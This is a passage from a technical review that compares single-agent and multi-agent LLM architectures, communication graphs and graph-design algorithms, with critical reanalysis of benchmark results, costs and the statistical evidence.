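In Kim and colleagues' experiments, peer links changed the results less than the choice of task did. The hybrid system scored 6.4 points higher than the centralized one on PlanCraft and about 2 points higher on Terminal-Bench, but it scored below the single agent on both. On Finance Agent, it scored 2.7 points lower than the centralized system. Across all runs, the two systems' success rates differed by about one point, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.542).

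The hybrid took an average of 44.3 turns per task, compared with 27.7 for the centralized system and 7.2 for the single agent. Its agents exchanged 0.24 messages per turn, and those of the centralized system exchanged 0.39. That is about 11 messages per task for both, so the hybrid's 17 extra turns apparently didn't lead to more messages. Coordination failures, such as two agents taking the same job or misreading a message, were more common in the hybrid, at 12.4 percent compared with 1.8 percent in the centralized system. Numerical errors that build up over several steps were also more common, at 26.4 percent compared with 18.3 percent.

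*AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, also reports that two coding agents working together did worse than one alone. Peer links are therefore most likely to help with narrow questions that need a quick answer, such as the format of a price, rather than with open-ended discussion.

### Overheads and error factors

Kim and colleagues summarize each architecture with an overhead and an error factor. The table's failure ratio is calculated from the success rates, which appear to cover only the four original benchmarks.

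| | Single agent | Independent | Debate | Centralized | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average turns | 7.2 | 11.4 | 26.1 | 27.7 | 44.3 |
| Overhead | 0% | 58% | 263% | 285% | 515% |
| Success | 46.6% | 37.0% | 47.7% | 46.3% | 45.2% |
| Error factor | 1.0 | 17.2 | 7.8 | 4.4 | 5.1 |
| Failure ratio | 1.00 | 1.18 | 0.98 | 1.01 | 1.03 |

The overhead percentages are exactly the increases in the average number of turns. The centralized system averages 27.7 turns and the single agent 7.2, a ratio of 3.85 and so an overhead of 285 percent. The paper presents these overheads as token budgets, which would mean that a hybrid uses 6.2 times the single agent's tokens. But turns differ in length, so the overhead in tokens could be higher or lower.

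The paper is also unclear about what was equal across the systems. It describes them as matched in their maximum number of iterations, with the single agent given more to make up for working alone. But the listed settings allow the single agent ten iterations, while three workers with three iterations in each of five rounds can take 45. The paper also describes all systems as matched at an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial. Yet the single agent achieved 67.7 successes per thousand tokens (apparently in percentage points), the centralized system 21.5 and the hybrid 13.6. Since all three succeeded about equally often, the centralized system must have used roughly three times as many tokens as the single agent, and the hybrid roughly five times as many.

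The teams' larger turn allowance matters most for Finance Agent, where the single agent covered only a limited range of material in a few searches. A fair baseline would let it search for as many turns as the team took. On PlanCraft, the teams' losses are more convincing because they did worse despite having more turns.

The single agent fails 53.4 percent of the time and the independent agents fail 63 percent of the time, a ratio of 1.18. For the centralized system, the ratio is almost exactly 1. Kim and colleagues put the ratio of failure rates at about 1.1 to 1.3. The independent system's error factor of 17.2 therefore doesn't mean that it gives 17 times as many wrong answers. That would be impossible, because even a team that failed every task would have only 1.87 times as many failures as the single agent.

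The larger figures come from an analysis of the tokens in the execution records. The paper defines them as the extra work that coordination failures cause, without giving a formula. In a summary from January 2026, Kim and colleagues instead describe the factor as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result, and call the central agent a "validation bottleneck" that stops mistakes. The first definition is hard to reconcile with the results, because the independent agents have by far the highest factor even though they exchange no messages and had no coordination failures.

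The high factor for independent agents also doesn't apply to voting, because the agents in these experiments don't vote. A wrong statement stays in the combined output even if two other agents contradict it, whereas a vote would remove many such errors with almost no extra computation.

A separate count of factual errors is better evidence that checking works. Architectures in which agents check each other's work reduced these errors by 22.7 percent on average, and by 31.4 percent on Finance Agent, where numerical outputs are easy to verify. The centralized system also forgot earlier facts less often (8.3 percent, compared with 15.8 to 25.2 percent for the single agent). These improvements did not raise overall success, which was 46.3 percent for the centralized system and 46.6 percent for the single agent. Either the errors that were removed rarely determined whether a task succeeded, or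 coordination caused about as many failures as it prevented.

### When a single agent is already good enough

Kim and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts a configuration's success from the model's general ability, the number of tools, the number of agents, the single agent's score and measures such as the overhead. The part that involves the number of agents is

0.040·L − 0.236·P·L,

where L is the logarithm of the number of agents plus one, and P is the single agent's score. Both are in standard deviations from their average. Adding agents helps as long as 0.040 is larger than 0.236·P, which means up to P = 0.17. That corresponds to a single-agent success rate of about 45 percent. Above it, the regression predicts that more agents lower the score.

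The full regression can also be used to choose an architecture by predicting a score for each and taking the highest. This method identified the best architecture for 87 percent of the configurations held out from the fitting, compared with 54 percent for a version based only on the model's ability and 20 percent for random choice. However, the held-out configurations came from benchmarks that were also used in the fitting. The regression predicted success rates poorly on a benchmark left out entirely, which is the kind of prediction a developer with a new task would need. The January summary, which covers only the four original benchmarks, gives the same 87 percent, so the figure may not include the coding tasks.

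The full regression explains 37.3 percent of the variation in held-out results, down from 51.3 percent before the data included the two coding benchmarks. A version with only the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36.0 percent, so the detailed measures of coordination add very little.

The error factor doesn't predict success in this regression (p = 0.658), but that doesn't prove that spreading errors are harmless. Kim and colleagues give each architecture one error factor, one overhead and one message rate, which they apply to all its configurations. With only five architectures, the regression can't reliably separate the effects of these measures.

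The 45 percent threshold is also uncertain. It depends on an estimate of 0.040, which has a 95 percent interval from −0.074 to 0.155. Even with the other number fixed, the threshold could lie anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average single-agent score to 0.66 above it. The p-value for the term representing a smaller benefit when the single agent is strong rises from 0.004 to 0.105 once the analysis allows for similarities between results from the same benchmark. Kim and colleagues call this saturation their most robust finding, but the coefficient that stays significant is a different, positive one, which shows only that systems tend to score higher on tasks where the single agent does.

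Adding a central agent doesn't always help on benchmarks where single agents score low. Single agents averaged between 31 and 35 percent on Finance Agent, BrowseComp-Plus and Terminal-Bench. Adding a central agent raised the average score by 81 percent on Finance Agent, left it unchanged on BrowseComp-Plus and lowered it by 19 percent on Terminal-Bench.

A further test used GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, which are newer than the nine models used to fit the regression. All three have the same general ability score, so the regression makes the same predictions for them. The table shows success rates, in percent, on the 100 BrowseComp-Plus tasks.

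| | Single agent | Independent | Debate | Centralized | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 52.1 | 41.3 | 49.6 | 48.0 | 56.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 45 | 35 | 48 | 48 | 39 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 36 | 40 | 50 | 44 | 44 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34 | 36 | 40 | 48 | 40 |

The regression predicted that the hybrid would do best with all three models, but it did not do best with any of them. With GPT-5.2, the hybrid scored six points lower than a single agent. The central agent improved on the single agent with all three models, by 3, 8 and 14 points. Since all three single agents scored at or below 45 percent, the simple threshold did better here than the full regression.

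### The coding results model by model

The SWE-bench Verified ranking rests on 20 tasks. With nine models, each architecture had 180 attempts, of which the single agent solved 94, the hybrid 92, the centralized system 91, debate 89 and the independent agents 80. The order of the first four could easily change with another 20 tasks. (These averages include Gemini 3 Flash, which the count of 260 configurations leaves out. Dropping it doesn't change the ranking.)

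Models can differ widely even when the averages are similar. GPT-5 nano solved 1 of the 20 tasks alone and 7 with a central agent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 14 to 10. The next table groups the models by whether their single agent solved at least 45 percent of the tasks, and gives each group's average success rate in percent.

| | Single agent | Independent | Debate | Centralized | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
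| SWE-bench, 3 weaker models | 20.0 | 36.7 | 30.0 | 36.7 | 36.7 |
| SWE-bench, 6 stronger models | 68.3 | 48.3 | 59.2 | 57.5 | 58.3 |
| Terminal-Bench, 6 weaker models | 24.2 | 32.5 | 27.5 | 24.2 | 24.2 |
| Terminal-Bench, 3 stronger models | 55.0 | 40.0 | 41.7 | 35.0 | 40.0 |

The stronger models did worse with every kind of team on both benchmarks. The weaker models improved considerably on SWE-bench, but they did just as well with independent agents as with a central one. On Terminal-Bench, independent agents raised the weaker models' average by about 8 points and debate raised it by about 3, while the centralized and hybrid teams added nothing. So where teams improved the coding results, the gains seem to have come more from additional attempts than from coordination.

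Grouping models by a noisy single-agent score exaggerates both effects, because a model that scored low by chance is placed in the weaker group and then appears to improve. Judging from the spread of the scores, this accounts for only a few of the 17 points that the weaker models gained on SWE-bench.

A similar problem affects the main check of the threshold on coding tasks. Kim and colleagues report that the threshold held in 94 percent of 16 cases. The individual scores give the same figure, 15 out of 16, if a case below the 45 percent threshold counts as a success whenever the best of the four teams beat the single agent. But if all five systems were equally good, the best team would still beat the single agent about four times out of five, so the nine cases below the threshold are weak evidence. The other seven are more informative, because no team beat the single agent in six of them,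 and the chance of that in any one case would be only about one in five if the systems were equally good.

Current models have nearly exhausted SWE-bench Verified on their own, so finding out whether teams help them requires larger tasks.

### Building web applications with GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5

Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) used tasks of this kind. In Vibe Code Bench, an agent builds a complete web application from a product description. Other agents then test the application in a browser, and the score is the share of tests it passes. The work divides naturally into a database, a server, an interface and deployment, and the browser tests reveal parts that don't fit together.

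The experiment tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 applications, running each model both as a single agent and as a team. In the teams, a lead agent could run up to five subagents at once and was instructed to split the work into independent parts, delegate them, and then integrate and verify the result. Each model ran at medium and at maximum reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much reasoning the model does.

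| | Score | Cost per application | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sol, medium, single agent | 77.6% | $1.22 | 12.4 min |
| Sol, medium, team | 84.9% | $3.07 | 11.9 min |
| Sol, maximum, single agent | 89.0% | $4.82 | 38.4 min |
| Sol, maximum, team | 90.4% | $8.54 | 27.6 min |
| Opus, medium, single agent | 91.5% | $4.08 | 20.3 min |
| Opus, medium, team | 91.2% | $9.10 | 26.6 min |
| Opus, maximum, single agent | 89.8% | $23.77 | 74.7 min |
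| Opus, maximum, team | 93.2% | $122 | 174.1 min |

The teams cost between 1.8 and 5.1 times as much as the single agents. Only Sol's gain at medium effort was statistically significant (7.3 points, 95 percent interval 2.3 to 12.4, p = 0.005), and it remains so after a Bonferroni correction for the four comparisons. The other three differences were between −0.3 and +3.4 points. For Opus at maximum effort, the interval runs from −1.4 to +8.3 points, so a useful gain is still possible, but the team costs about $98 more per application.

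Sol's single agent improved by 11.4 points when it moved from medium to maximum effort, which is more than the team added. At maximum effort, it cost 1.6 times as much as the medium-effort team and took three times as long. Vals AI didn't test a single agent at the team's price of $3.07, but the two results on either side of that price allow an estimate. A single agent would score about 83.5 percent if the score rises linearly with cost, or about 85.3 percent if it rises with the logarithm of cost. The team's 84.9 percent lies between these values, so the evidence doesn't favor either the team or the single agent at an equal budget.

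The team's clearer advantage was speed. At medium effort, it gained its 7.3 points without taking longer, whereas a single agent needs more time to think more. Switching models was a better option still, since Opus as a single agent at medium effort scored higher than Sol's best team for less than half the price.

Sol's lead agent divided the application among parallel subagents within the first few minutes and tested the result itself. Opus's lead agent usually began by writing down how the parts would fit together, then delegated in waves, with some subagents building and others testing. Opus's approach guards against mismatched parts, but each wave has to wait for the one before, and its teams took up to 2.3 times as long as single Opus agents.

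Most of the additional cost came from rereading stored tokens, which are cheap individually but add up at high volume. Each subagent has its own context with the product description and its work so far, and the software sends all of it again with every model call. At maximum effort, Opus's subagents read a median of 224 million stored tokens per application and the lead read 17 million, compared with 55 million for the single agent.

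Each of the eight setups ran only once, so the intervals reflect variation between applications but not between repeated runs. The experiment also lacked a baseline of several independent builds. Two of Sol's medium-effort builds would cost $2.44, less than the team, and an agent could try both and submit the better one. Without that comparison, the seven-point gain can't be credited to the division of labor.

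### Folding subagents back into one agent

Companies that build products on these models face the same choice, and Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) now advises many of them to use fewer subagents. It describes large organizations in which each team builds an agent for its own area and a coordinator manages them, so the system mirrors the organization chart. In comparisons across several of Anthropic's customers, a single agent often produced better results than either a team of subagents or one agent with an enormous prompt, and it was frequently cheaper and faster.

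The single agent in these comparisons starts with a short system prompt and loads skills, which are written instructions for a particular kind of task, only when it needs them. This keeps irrelevant material out of its context, one of the main benefits of delegation, without a handoff. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab*, an account of the advice, that handoffs between agents lose details because each one is a summary. Each team also tests only its own subagent, so nobody measures whether the whole system works.

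The evidence behind this advice is thin. One unnamed customer measured roughly twice the speed after leaving its multi-agent design, and another, also unnamed, found that a dozen specialized subagents slowed its service and made its tone inconsistent. Anthropic also chose its examples from projects that benefited from the change. Most of these systems serve customers or handle business processes, tasks quite unlike competition mathematics. However, the advice agrees with the results for stronger models in Kim and colleagues' coding tests, and it comes from a company that earns more when its customers use more tokens.

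Anthropic still recommends subagents when a long context measurably lowers a single agent's performance, when several tasks can run in parallel in fresh contexts that the system can discard afterward, and when one agent struggles to choose among its tools or has conflicting instructions. It also considers them effective for verification and for separating permissions. For example, a company might let one agent read customers' emails and allow only another to issue refunds. This separation can justify the extra agent even if it doesn't improve accuracy.

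## Comparing fixed graphs with graphs chosen by an algorithm

In most of the systems described so far, a developer decides which agent reads whose work, and every question goes through the same graph. Several research groups have built algorithms that choose the graph, often a new one for each question. To test these algorithms, they ran standard fixed graphs on the same questions with the same model, so the fixed graphs can also be compared directly with each other.

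### Fixed graphs on the same questions

*MetaGen* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared five fixed graphs using DeepSeek-V3, and *GoAgent* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared four using GPT-4o. *Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) provides a third set of results, using Qwen3-8B.

A star graph is structured like a centralized system, and a complete graph like a full debate. In a tree, the links branch out from one agent, and in a layered graph, each row of agents passes its work to the next. A random graph connects agents at random. The table shows accuracy in percent. The single agent reasons step by step, and the DeepSeek-V3 vote uses ten answers.

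| | GSM8K, DeepSeek-V3 | GSM8K, GPT-4o | GSM8K, Qwen3-8B | HumanEval, DeepSeek-V3 | HumanEval, GPT-4o | HumanEval, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 93.1 | 86.5 | 91.8 | 89.0 | 74.7 | 87.6 |
| Vote | 93.9 | 81.6 | 92.5 | 84.1 | 79.8 | 87.1 |
| Chain | 92.0 | 88.3 | 91.1 | 90.2 | 81.4 | 86.3 |
| Star | 94.5 | – | 90.8 | 89.6 | – | 83.3 |
| Tree | 77.5 | 85.2 | – | 93.9 | 80.5 | – |
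| Layered | – | – | 91.2 | – | – | 88.4 |
| Complete | 94.6 | 80.1 | 90.7 | 89.0 | 79.0 | 87.1 |
| Random | 95.4 | 86.9 | 91.0 | 92.1 | 82.7 | 86.9 |
| Best minus worst graph | 17.9 | 8.2 | 0.5 | 4.9 | 3.6 | 5.1 |

On the full GSM8K test set of 1,319 questions, a gap of more than two or three points between two graphs is unlikely to be due to chance, so the gaps with DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o are real. But one graph accounts for most of each gap. The DeepSeek-V3 scores differ by at most 3.4 points if the tree is excluded, and the GPT-4o scores differ by at most 3.1 if the complete graph is excluded.

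The tree was the best graph on HumanEval, but on GSM8K it scored almost 12 points lower than DeepSeek-V3 answering without step-by-step reasoning (89.3 percent). Lost or unreadable final answers might explain the low GSM8K score better than poor reasoning.

The HumanEval gaps are about as large as chance would produce. If all the graphs were equally good and any two disagreed on a tenth of the tasks, the best would beat the worst by roughly four points in a single run. *MetaGen* describes its scores as averages of three runs, which should reduce the noise. But all its HumanEval scores for single agents, votes and fixed graphs correspond to a whole number of solved tasks out of 164, which would rarely happen if they averaged three different runs.

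No graph is consistently best. The complete graph came second on GSM8K with DeepSeek-V3 and last with GPT-4o. The random graph came first or second in all four DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o columns, which suggests that the exact pattern of links matters little. One reason may be that the teams all end the same way. In *GoAgent*, a summarizer reads the whole discussion and writes the answer. In the Qwen3-8B team logs, a final agent receives every other agent's output, so in both cases the graph only determines what the agents read before they report.

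The best graphs also have little or no lead over a single agent on GSM8K. With Qwen3-8B, the single agent and the vote both beat all five graphs. With GPT-4o, the best graph beat the single agent by 1.8 points, which could be chance. With DeepSeek-V3, the random graph beat the single agent by 2.3 points and the vote by 1.5. But the single agent scored 95.8 percent, higher than any graph, when its prompt included a few worked examples. It also scored 92.1 percent on HumanEval, where only the tree did better.

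### Five topologies and five models

*Not Every Agent Needs the Strongest Model* (Cai, Xian and colleagues, 2026) tests five topologies with five models released in 2026. Its tasks are harder than GSM8K and HumanEval, on which current models score close to the maximum. The mathematics test, AGIEval-MATH, has 256 competition problems at the highest difficulty level. The coding test has 131 LiveCodeBench problems from February to May 2025.

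The topologies work as follows:

- In the independent version, three agents answer separately and a fixed rule combines their answers.
- In the centralized version, three specialists work in parallel and a fourth agent reads their output and writes the answer. On coding problems, the specialists only describe the algorithm, the difficult inputs and the running time, and the fourth agent writes the program.
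- In the sequential version, one agent answers and a second looks for errors, then another pair repeats this, starting from the first pair's work.
- The decentralized version is a debate among three agents, with one revision and a final vote.
- In the dynamic version, a selector model chooses which of five roles should work next, for at most five steps.

The table shows accuracy in percent for the weakest and strongest models and the average of all five.

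| | Math, Qwen3.5-4B | Math, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Math, five models | Code, Qwen3.5-4B | Code, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Code, five models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | – | 75.4 | – | – | 38.9 | – |
| Independent | 62.1 | 69.5 | 65.6 | 19.1 | 40.5 | 29.8 |
| Centralized | 62.1 | 76.2 | 71.5 | 18.3 | 32.8 | 28.2 |
| Sequential | 61.3 | 72.3 | 72.1 | 27.5 | 38.2 | 31.6 |
| Decentralized | 44.9 | 76.2 | 66.8 | 21.4 | 40.5 | 30.7 |
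| Dynamic | 74.2 | 76.6 | 76.1 | 29.0 | 40.5 | 35.4 |

The dynamic version had the highest average in both mathematics and coding. Among the centralized, sequential and decentralized versions, the sequential one had the highest average on both tasks, but it led the centralized version by only 0.6 points in mathematics and the decentralized version by 0.9 points in coding. The ranking varied by model. The highest mathematics score, 81.6 percent, came from a sequential team of Qwen3.5-27B agents.

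Changing the model affected scores somewhat more than changing the graph. The best and worst models differ by 13.9 points in mathematics and 15.4 in coding, averaged over the five topologies. The best and worst topologies differ by 10.5 and 7.2 points, averaged over the five models, but by only 6.5 and 3.4 without the dynamic version.

The independent and decentralized versions both use three agents and combine their answers mechanically, so comparing them comes close to isolating the effect of the messages. In mathematics, the decentralized version scored 17 points lower than the independent one with the weakest model, but 0.8 to 10.5 points higher with the other four. In coding, it did better with three models, worse with one and the same with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. But its agents also answered twice, and no control group revised its answers without messages. The independent version is also a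 weak baseline, because with DeepSeek-V4-Pro it scored six points lower in mathematics than a single agent, and a sound voting method should not lower the score.

The best DeepSeek-V4-Pro teams beat the single agent by three mathematics problems and two coding problems, which could easily be chance. The centralized team cost about five times as much as the single agent on both tasks and scored six points lower in coding.

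With the weakest model, the dynamic version scored 12 points higher in mathematics than the next best topology. With Qwen3.5-4B, it came within about a point of a single DeepSeek-V4-Pro agent at roughly a twentieth of the cost. That figure apparently excludes the selector, which ran on a larger model. The dynamic version also used different role prompts, and there is no single-agent score for Qwen3.5-4B, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from choosing the order of work.

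Cai and colleagues also built a method that searches for a model and a prompt to assign to each role. In the centralized topology, the resulting mixed team averaged 70.4 percent over five benchmarks. A team running only DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with optimized prompts, scored 69.8 percent and cost almost seven times as much. So some roles may not need a strong model, whichever graph connects the agents. The search could use 50 questions from each test set, but not their answers.

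### How an algorithm chooses a graph

G-Designer, a common baseline in this research, creates a graph for each question by scoring possible links. Suwannapichat, Changaival and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Guided Autoregressive Graph Generation for Efficient Multi-Agent Communication Topology Design*, summarize it as a neural network that encodes a template graph, with an extra node for the question, and decodes it into a new graph. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CARD*, describe a closely related method step by step:

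1. A text-embedding model turns the question and each agent's description into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of the text.
2. The agents become the nodes of a template graph, such as a chain or a star. The question becomes an additional node.
3. A small neural network mixes each agent's vector with those of its neighbors, then gives every possible link a probability.
4. The software keeps the links whose probability is above a threshold.
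5. The agents work and pass messages along these links, and the system combines their answers.
6. During training, the algorithm adjusts the small network to reduce −u + β Σ pᵢⱼcᵢⱼ. Here u measures success on the task, pᵢⱼ is the probability of the link from agent i to agent j, cᵢⱼ is its cost in tokens, and β sets how much a token counts.

The language models don't change. Suppose a solver, a programmer and a checker work on the problem about the baker's rolls. The network gives the link from solver to checker a probability of 0.9, the link from programmer to checker 0.6 and the link from solver to programmer 0.3. A threshold of 0.5 removes only the last link, so the checker reads the work of both other agents and the programmer sees only the problem.

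If each message uses 500 tokens, expected token use during training is 1.8 × 500 = 900. Let u be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let β be 0.0001, so that 100 tokens count as much as one percentage point of accuracy. Lowering the probability of the programmer's link from 0.6 to 0.1 saves 250 expected tokens, which is worthwhile unless it reduces accuracy by more than 2.5 points.

*CARD* also gives the network a description of current conditions, such as a model's price or whether a tool is available. The graph can then change with the conditions without retraining.

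### Pruning, generating and reusing graphs

Pruning methods start from a template graph and only remove parts of it. AgentPrune removes links, and AgentDropout removes both links and agents, so neither can add a link that the template lacks.

ARG-Designer builds each graph from scratch, one agent at a time. It chooses each agent's role, which earlier agents it reads, and when to stop adding agents. It is trained to imitate graphs that solved training questions, which doesn't directly reward small graphs. Suwannapichat and colleagues add a reward of 0.6 for a right answer, up to 0.3 for using few agents and up to 0.1 for using few links. A graph that gives a right answer therefore always scores higher than one that doesn't, whatever their sizes. Adding this reward reduced ARG-Designer's token use by an average of 20.5 percent at about the same accuracy.

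*GoAgent* adds agents in groups, such as one that breaks up the problem, one that solves it and one that checks the result. When the algorithm added single agents instead, the HumanEval score fell from 94.2 to 91.7 percent, or by about four tasks.

*MetaGen* writes new roles for each question and changes prompts and links after errors or failed tests. It also learns from whether its earlier answers passed evaluation. If that feedback comes from the benchmark's own answers or hidden tests, its scores are not comparable with those of a system that has no access to them.

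*Learning Who Talks to Whom* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) redraws the graph after every round. Each agent chooses whether to send messages, request them or work alone.

Yu and colleagues argue that generating new graphs is unnecessary. Their method stores up to 16 graphs that solved training questions. For a new question, it picks a few candidates and selects one by predicted accuracy and token use. They found that successful graphs fell into about six types, however many the method could store. But the training data came from only six fixed graphs, so this doesn't show that six are enough.

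Their comparison with fixed graphs is better evidence. With GPT-4o mini, the best of the complete, chain and star graphs came within 1.4 points of every generated graph in all seven settings. The selection step mainly saves tokens. Choosing at random among the stored candidates changed accuracy by at most 1.5 points, but raised token use on GSM8K from 927 to 1,249 per question.

Yu and colleagues also found that graphs with fewer links tended to use more tokens, with a correlation of about −0.4. On MATH, a chain used 2.9 times as many tokens as a complete graph, apparently because agents that read less wrote longer answers. Penalizing links to reduce token use can therefore increase it.

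### Removing agents and links

To find out which links matter, Li, He and colleagues removed one link at a time from designed graphs. For each link, they ran the team five times with it and five times without it. A link scored highly if removing it lowered accuracy or made the final answers less consistent. They then trained a small network to predict which parts of a new graph to keep.

By default, the method removes a quarter of the links and a fifth of the agents. The table shows how this pruning affected G-Designer's graphs on six benchmarks with Qwen3-8B.

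| Removed | Average accuracy | HumanEval | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.6% | 88.4% | – |
| 75% of links | 90.1% | 89.4% | −5.3% |
| 25% of links, 20% of agents | 90.7% | 90.7% | −25.1% |
| 25% of links, 40% of agents | 88.7% | 81.9% | −42.6% |

The team performed as well with a quarter of its links as with all of them. The final agent still received every answer, so the team with few links was close to a group of independent agents whose answers one agent merges. The messages between the other agents apparently added little. However, the choice of which links to remove had some effect, because removing them at random usually lowered accuracy on HumanEval and MMLU.

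Removing links alone saved few tokens, because every agent still had to write an answer. Removing agents saved far more, but removing two fifths of them lowered the HumanEval score by 6.5 points, or about eight of the 124 tasks.

In one example, a painter has finished five of 12 rooms, and each room takes seven hours. All four agents in the original team calculated that 49 hours of work remained. The smaller team left out the mathematical analyst, whose work had only repeated what the others found. Its three agents gave the same answer and used 4,567 tokens instead of 6,383.

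Another team answered a question correctly with its original five agents but incorrectly with fewer. The question asked which worker uses a "paddy wagon," and the correct answer was a police officer. The smaller team lacked the agent that had linked the term to the police. This time, the mathematician agent took it to mean a wagon for rice and chose a rice farmer, and the historian agent read that answer and agreed. The other two agents still favored the police officer, but the final agent chose the farmer.

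These examples can't prove what the removed agents contributed, because the two versions of each team ran separately with random sampling. In a third case, the team's answer went from wrong to right after one agent was removed, but another agent, which read only the question in both runs, had also switched from a wrong answer to the right one.

The reported token savings don't include the tokens used to test the links. With six links per graph, ten runs per link and 40 training questions, the tests take 2,400 team runs per benchmark. At GSM8K's average token use, the savings would offset the tokens used in testing only after about 5,500 questions.

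### Designed graphs against a vote

The table compares designed graphs with a vote on GSM8K. The last column gives the highest score any designed graph reached in the same study.

| GSM8K accuracy (percent) | Single agent | Vote | G-Designer | Best designed graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 93.1 | 93.9 | 96.3 | 96.4 |
| GPT-4o | 86.5 | 81.6 | 93.8 | 95.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 86.5 | 87.0 | 91.5 | 94.8 |
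| Qwen3-8B | 91.8 | 92.5 | 93.1 | 94.1 |

Designed graphs beat the vote with every model, but the vote scored low in the two cases where their lead was largest. With GPT-4o, the vote scored five points lower than a single step-by-step answer. With GPT-4o mini, the vote and a single direct answer both scored 87.0 percent, while a vote with the same model scored 92.6 percent in *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*. Against that score, the lead of the best designed graph shrinks from 7.8 points to 2.2. The lead is 2.5 points with DeepSeek-V3 and 1.6 with Qwen3-8B, and with DeepSeek-V3 a single agent with worked examples comes within 0.6 points of the best designed graph.

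The vote and the team use different numbers of tokens in all of these accuracy comparisons. With Qwen3-8B, G-Designer used about 1,175 tokens per GSM8K question, enough for perhaps three or four independent answers. A vote among that many answers might score about the same as the one in the table, so the small lead could remain if both used the same number of tokens, but the experiment didn't test this.

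On harder mathematics, designed graphs have a larger lead over a single agent. In tests by Wu and colleagues with five models, G-Designer averaged 72.7 percent on MATH, compared with 64.3 percent for a single step-by-step agent, and it beat the single agent with every model. On HumanEval, G-Designer scored about a point lower than the single agent.

In *Learning Who Talks to Whom*, GPT-OSS-120B solved 60.0 percent of AIME 2025 with a direct prompt, 73.3 percent with G-Designer and 83.3 percent with a graph redrawn each round. On AIME 2026, G-Designer scored 3.3 points lower than the direct prompt, and the redrawn graph scored 6.7 points higher than the direct prompt. Neither comparison included a vote, although AIME answers are easy to vote on.

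The evidence that designing the graph saves tokens is much stronger. Li, He and colleagues applied their pruning to graphs from four designers on six benchmarks. Token use fell in all 24 cases, and accuracy rose in 16. Applied to complete graphs, the same pruning reduced tokens on GSM8K by 36.5 percent and raised accuracy by 0.6 points. This matches the earlier results for sparse debate. However, a team can use fewer tokens than a complete graph and still use more than a vote.

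The main argument for choosing the graph with an algorithm is that no fixed graph is best for every task. In tests by Yu and colleagues, the complete graph did best on MATH, the star on HumanEval with identical agents, and the chain on MMLU, with gaps of up to 4.3 points. Finding the best fixed graph for a new task takes test runs, as does training an algorithm to choose one. Suwannapichat and colleagues add that a fixed team puts easy questions through the same steps as hard ones, even when a single model call would be enough.

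The first argument supports choosing a graph for each kind of task, which is also the aim of the selection rule from Kim and colleagues. A developer could do this by running three fixed graphs on 50 sample questions and keeping the best one. Choosing a graph for every question is worthwhile only if the best graph also varies within a benchmark and the algorithm can predict which graph is best. The second argument is stronger, because a system that recognizes easy questions can save tokens by using fewer agents on them, even if it never improves accuracy.

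## Tracing which errors are corrected and which spread

A team that corrects ten wrong answers and makes nine right ones wrong has the same net gain as a team that corrects one and makes none wrong, but a developer would improve the two teams in different ways. Telling them apart requires a record of each agent's answers and the messages it read between them, because an accuracy score reflects only the net gain.

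### Counting corrections and corruptions

The evaluator can measure both kinds of change as follows:

1. Save each agent's answer before it reads any messages, and again after the last round.
2. Mark both answers as right, wrong or unreadable.
3. Count the answers that stay right, stay wrong, change from wrong to right and change from right to wrong.
4. Divide the corrections by the number of answers that were wrong at first, and the corruptions by the number that were right at first.

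Unreadable answers need their own label because a readable, correct answer in a later round can make them look like corrected errors. In Batra and colleagues' debates, unreadable answers were most common in round zero.

Suppose a team starts with 60 right answers out of 100, corrects 40 percent of the wrong ones and corrupts 10 percent of the right ones:

| | Right after | Wrong after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
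| Right before | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Wrong before | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

Accuracy rises from 60 to 70 percent. If the same team starts with 90 right answers, it corrects 4 of the 10 wrong ones and corrupts 9 of the 90 right ones, so accuracy falls to 85 percent. Let p be the starting accuracy, c the correction rate and d the corruption rate. The gains and losses are equal when c(1 − p) = dp, which gives

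p = c / (c + d) = 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8.

This team therefore raises accuracy if it starts below 80 percent and lowers it if it starts above. The calculation assumes that both rates stay the same. A stronger model's mistakes are usually on harder questions, so its correction rate may be lower, and the evaluator has to measure both rates again for each model.

Counting changes as a share of all answers can give the wrong impression of whether agents abandon right answers more readily than wrong ones. *HCP-MAD* reports that in ordinary debate on MMLU, 6.1 percent of all answers changed from wrong to right and 14.9 percent from right to wrong. Because 81.7 percent of the answers were right at first, the debate corrected 33 percent of the wrong answers and corrupted only 18 percent of the right ones. It still lowered accuracy, because at these rates debate raises accuracy only when fewer than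 65 percent of answers are right at first. The selective method in the same comparison also corrected about a third of the wrong answers, and its advantage came almost entirely from corrupting just 1.4 percent of the right ones.

Agents sometimes give up right answers more readily than wrong ones, as *Beyond Answer Sharing* (2026) found on AIME for two debate methods with Qwen3-30B agents. When this happens, the break-even accuracy is below 50 percent.

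The two-by-two table also doesn't show changes from one wrong answer to another. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) examined 487 cases on MMLU-Pro in which an agent kept its answer when it reflected alone or saw only its peers' answers, but adopted a peer's answer after reading the full reasoning. Of these changes, 30 percent were corrections, 34 percent were corruptions and 36 percent led from one wrong answer to another. The last group doesn't affect the agents' average accuracy, but it can turn scattered mistakes into a wrong majority.

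### Five arrangements of the same agents

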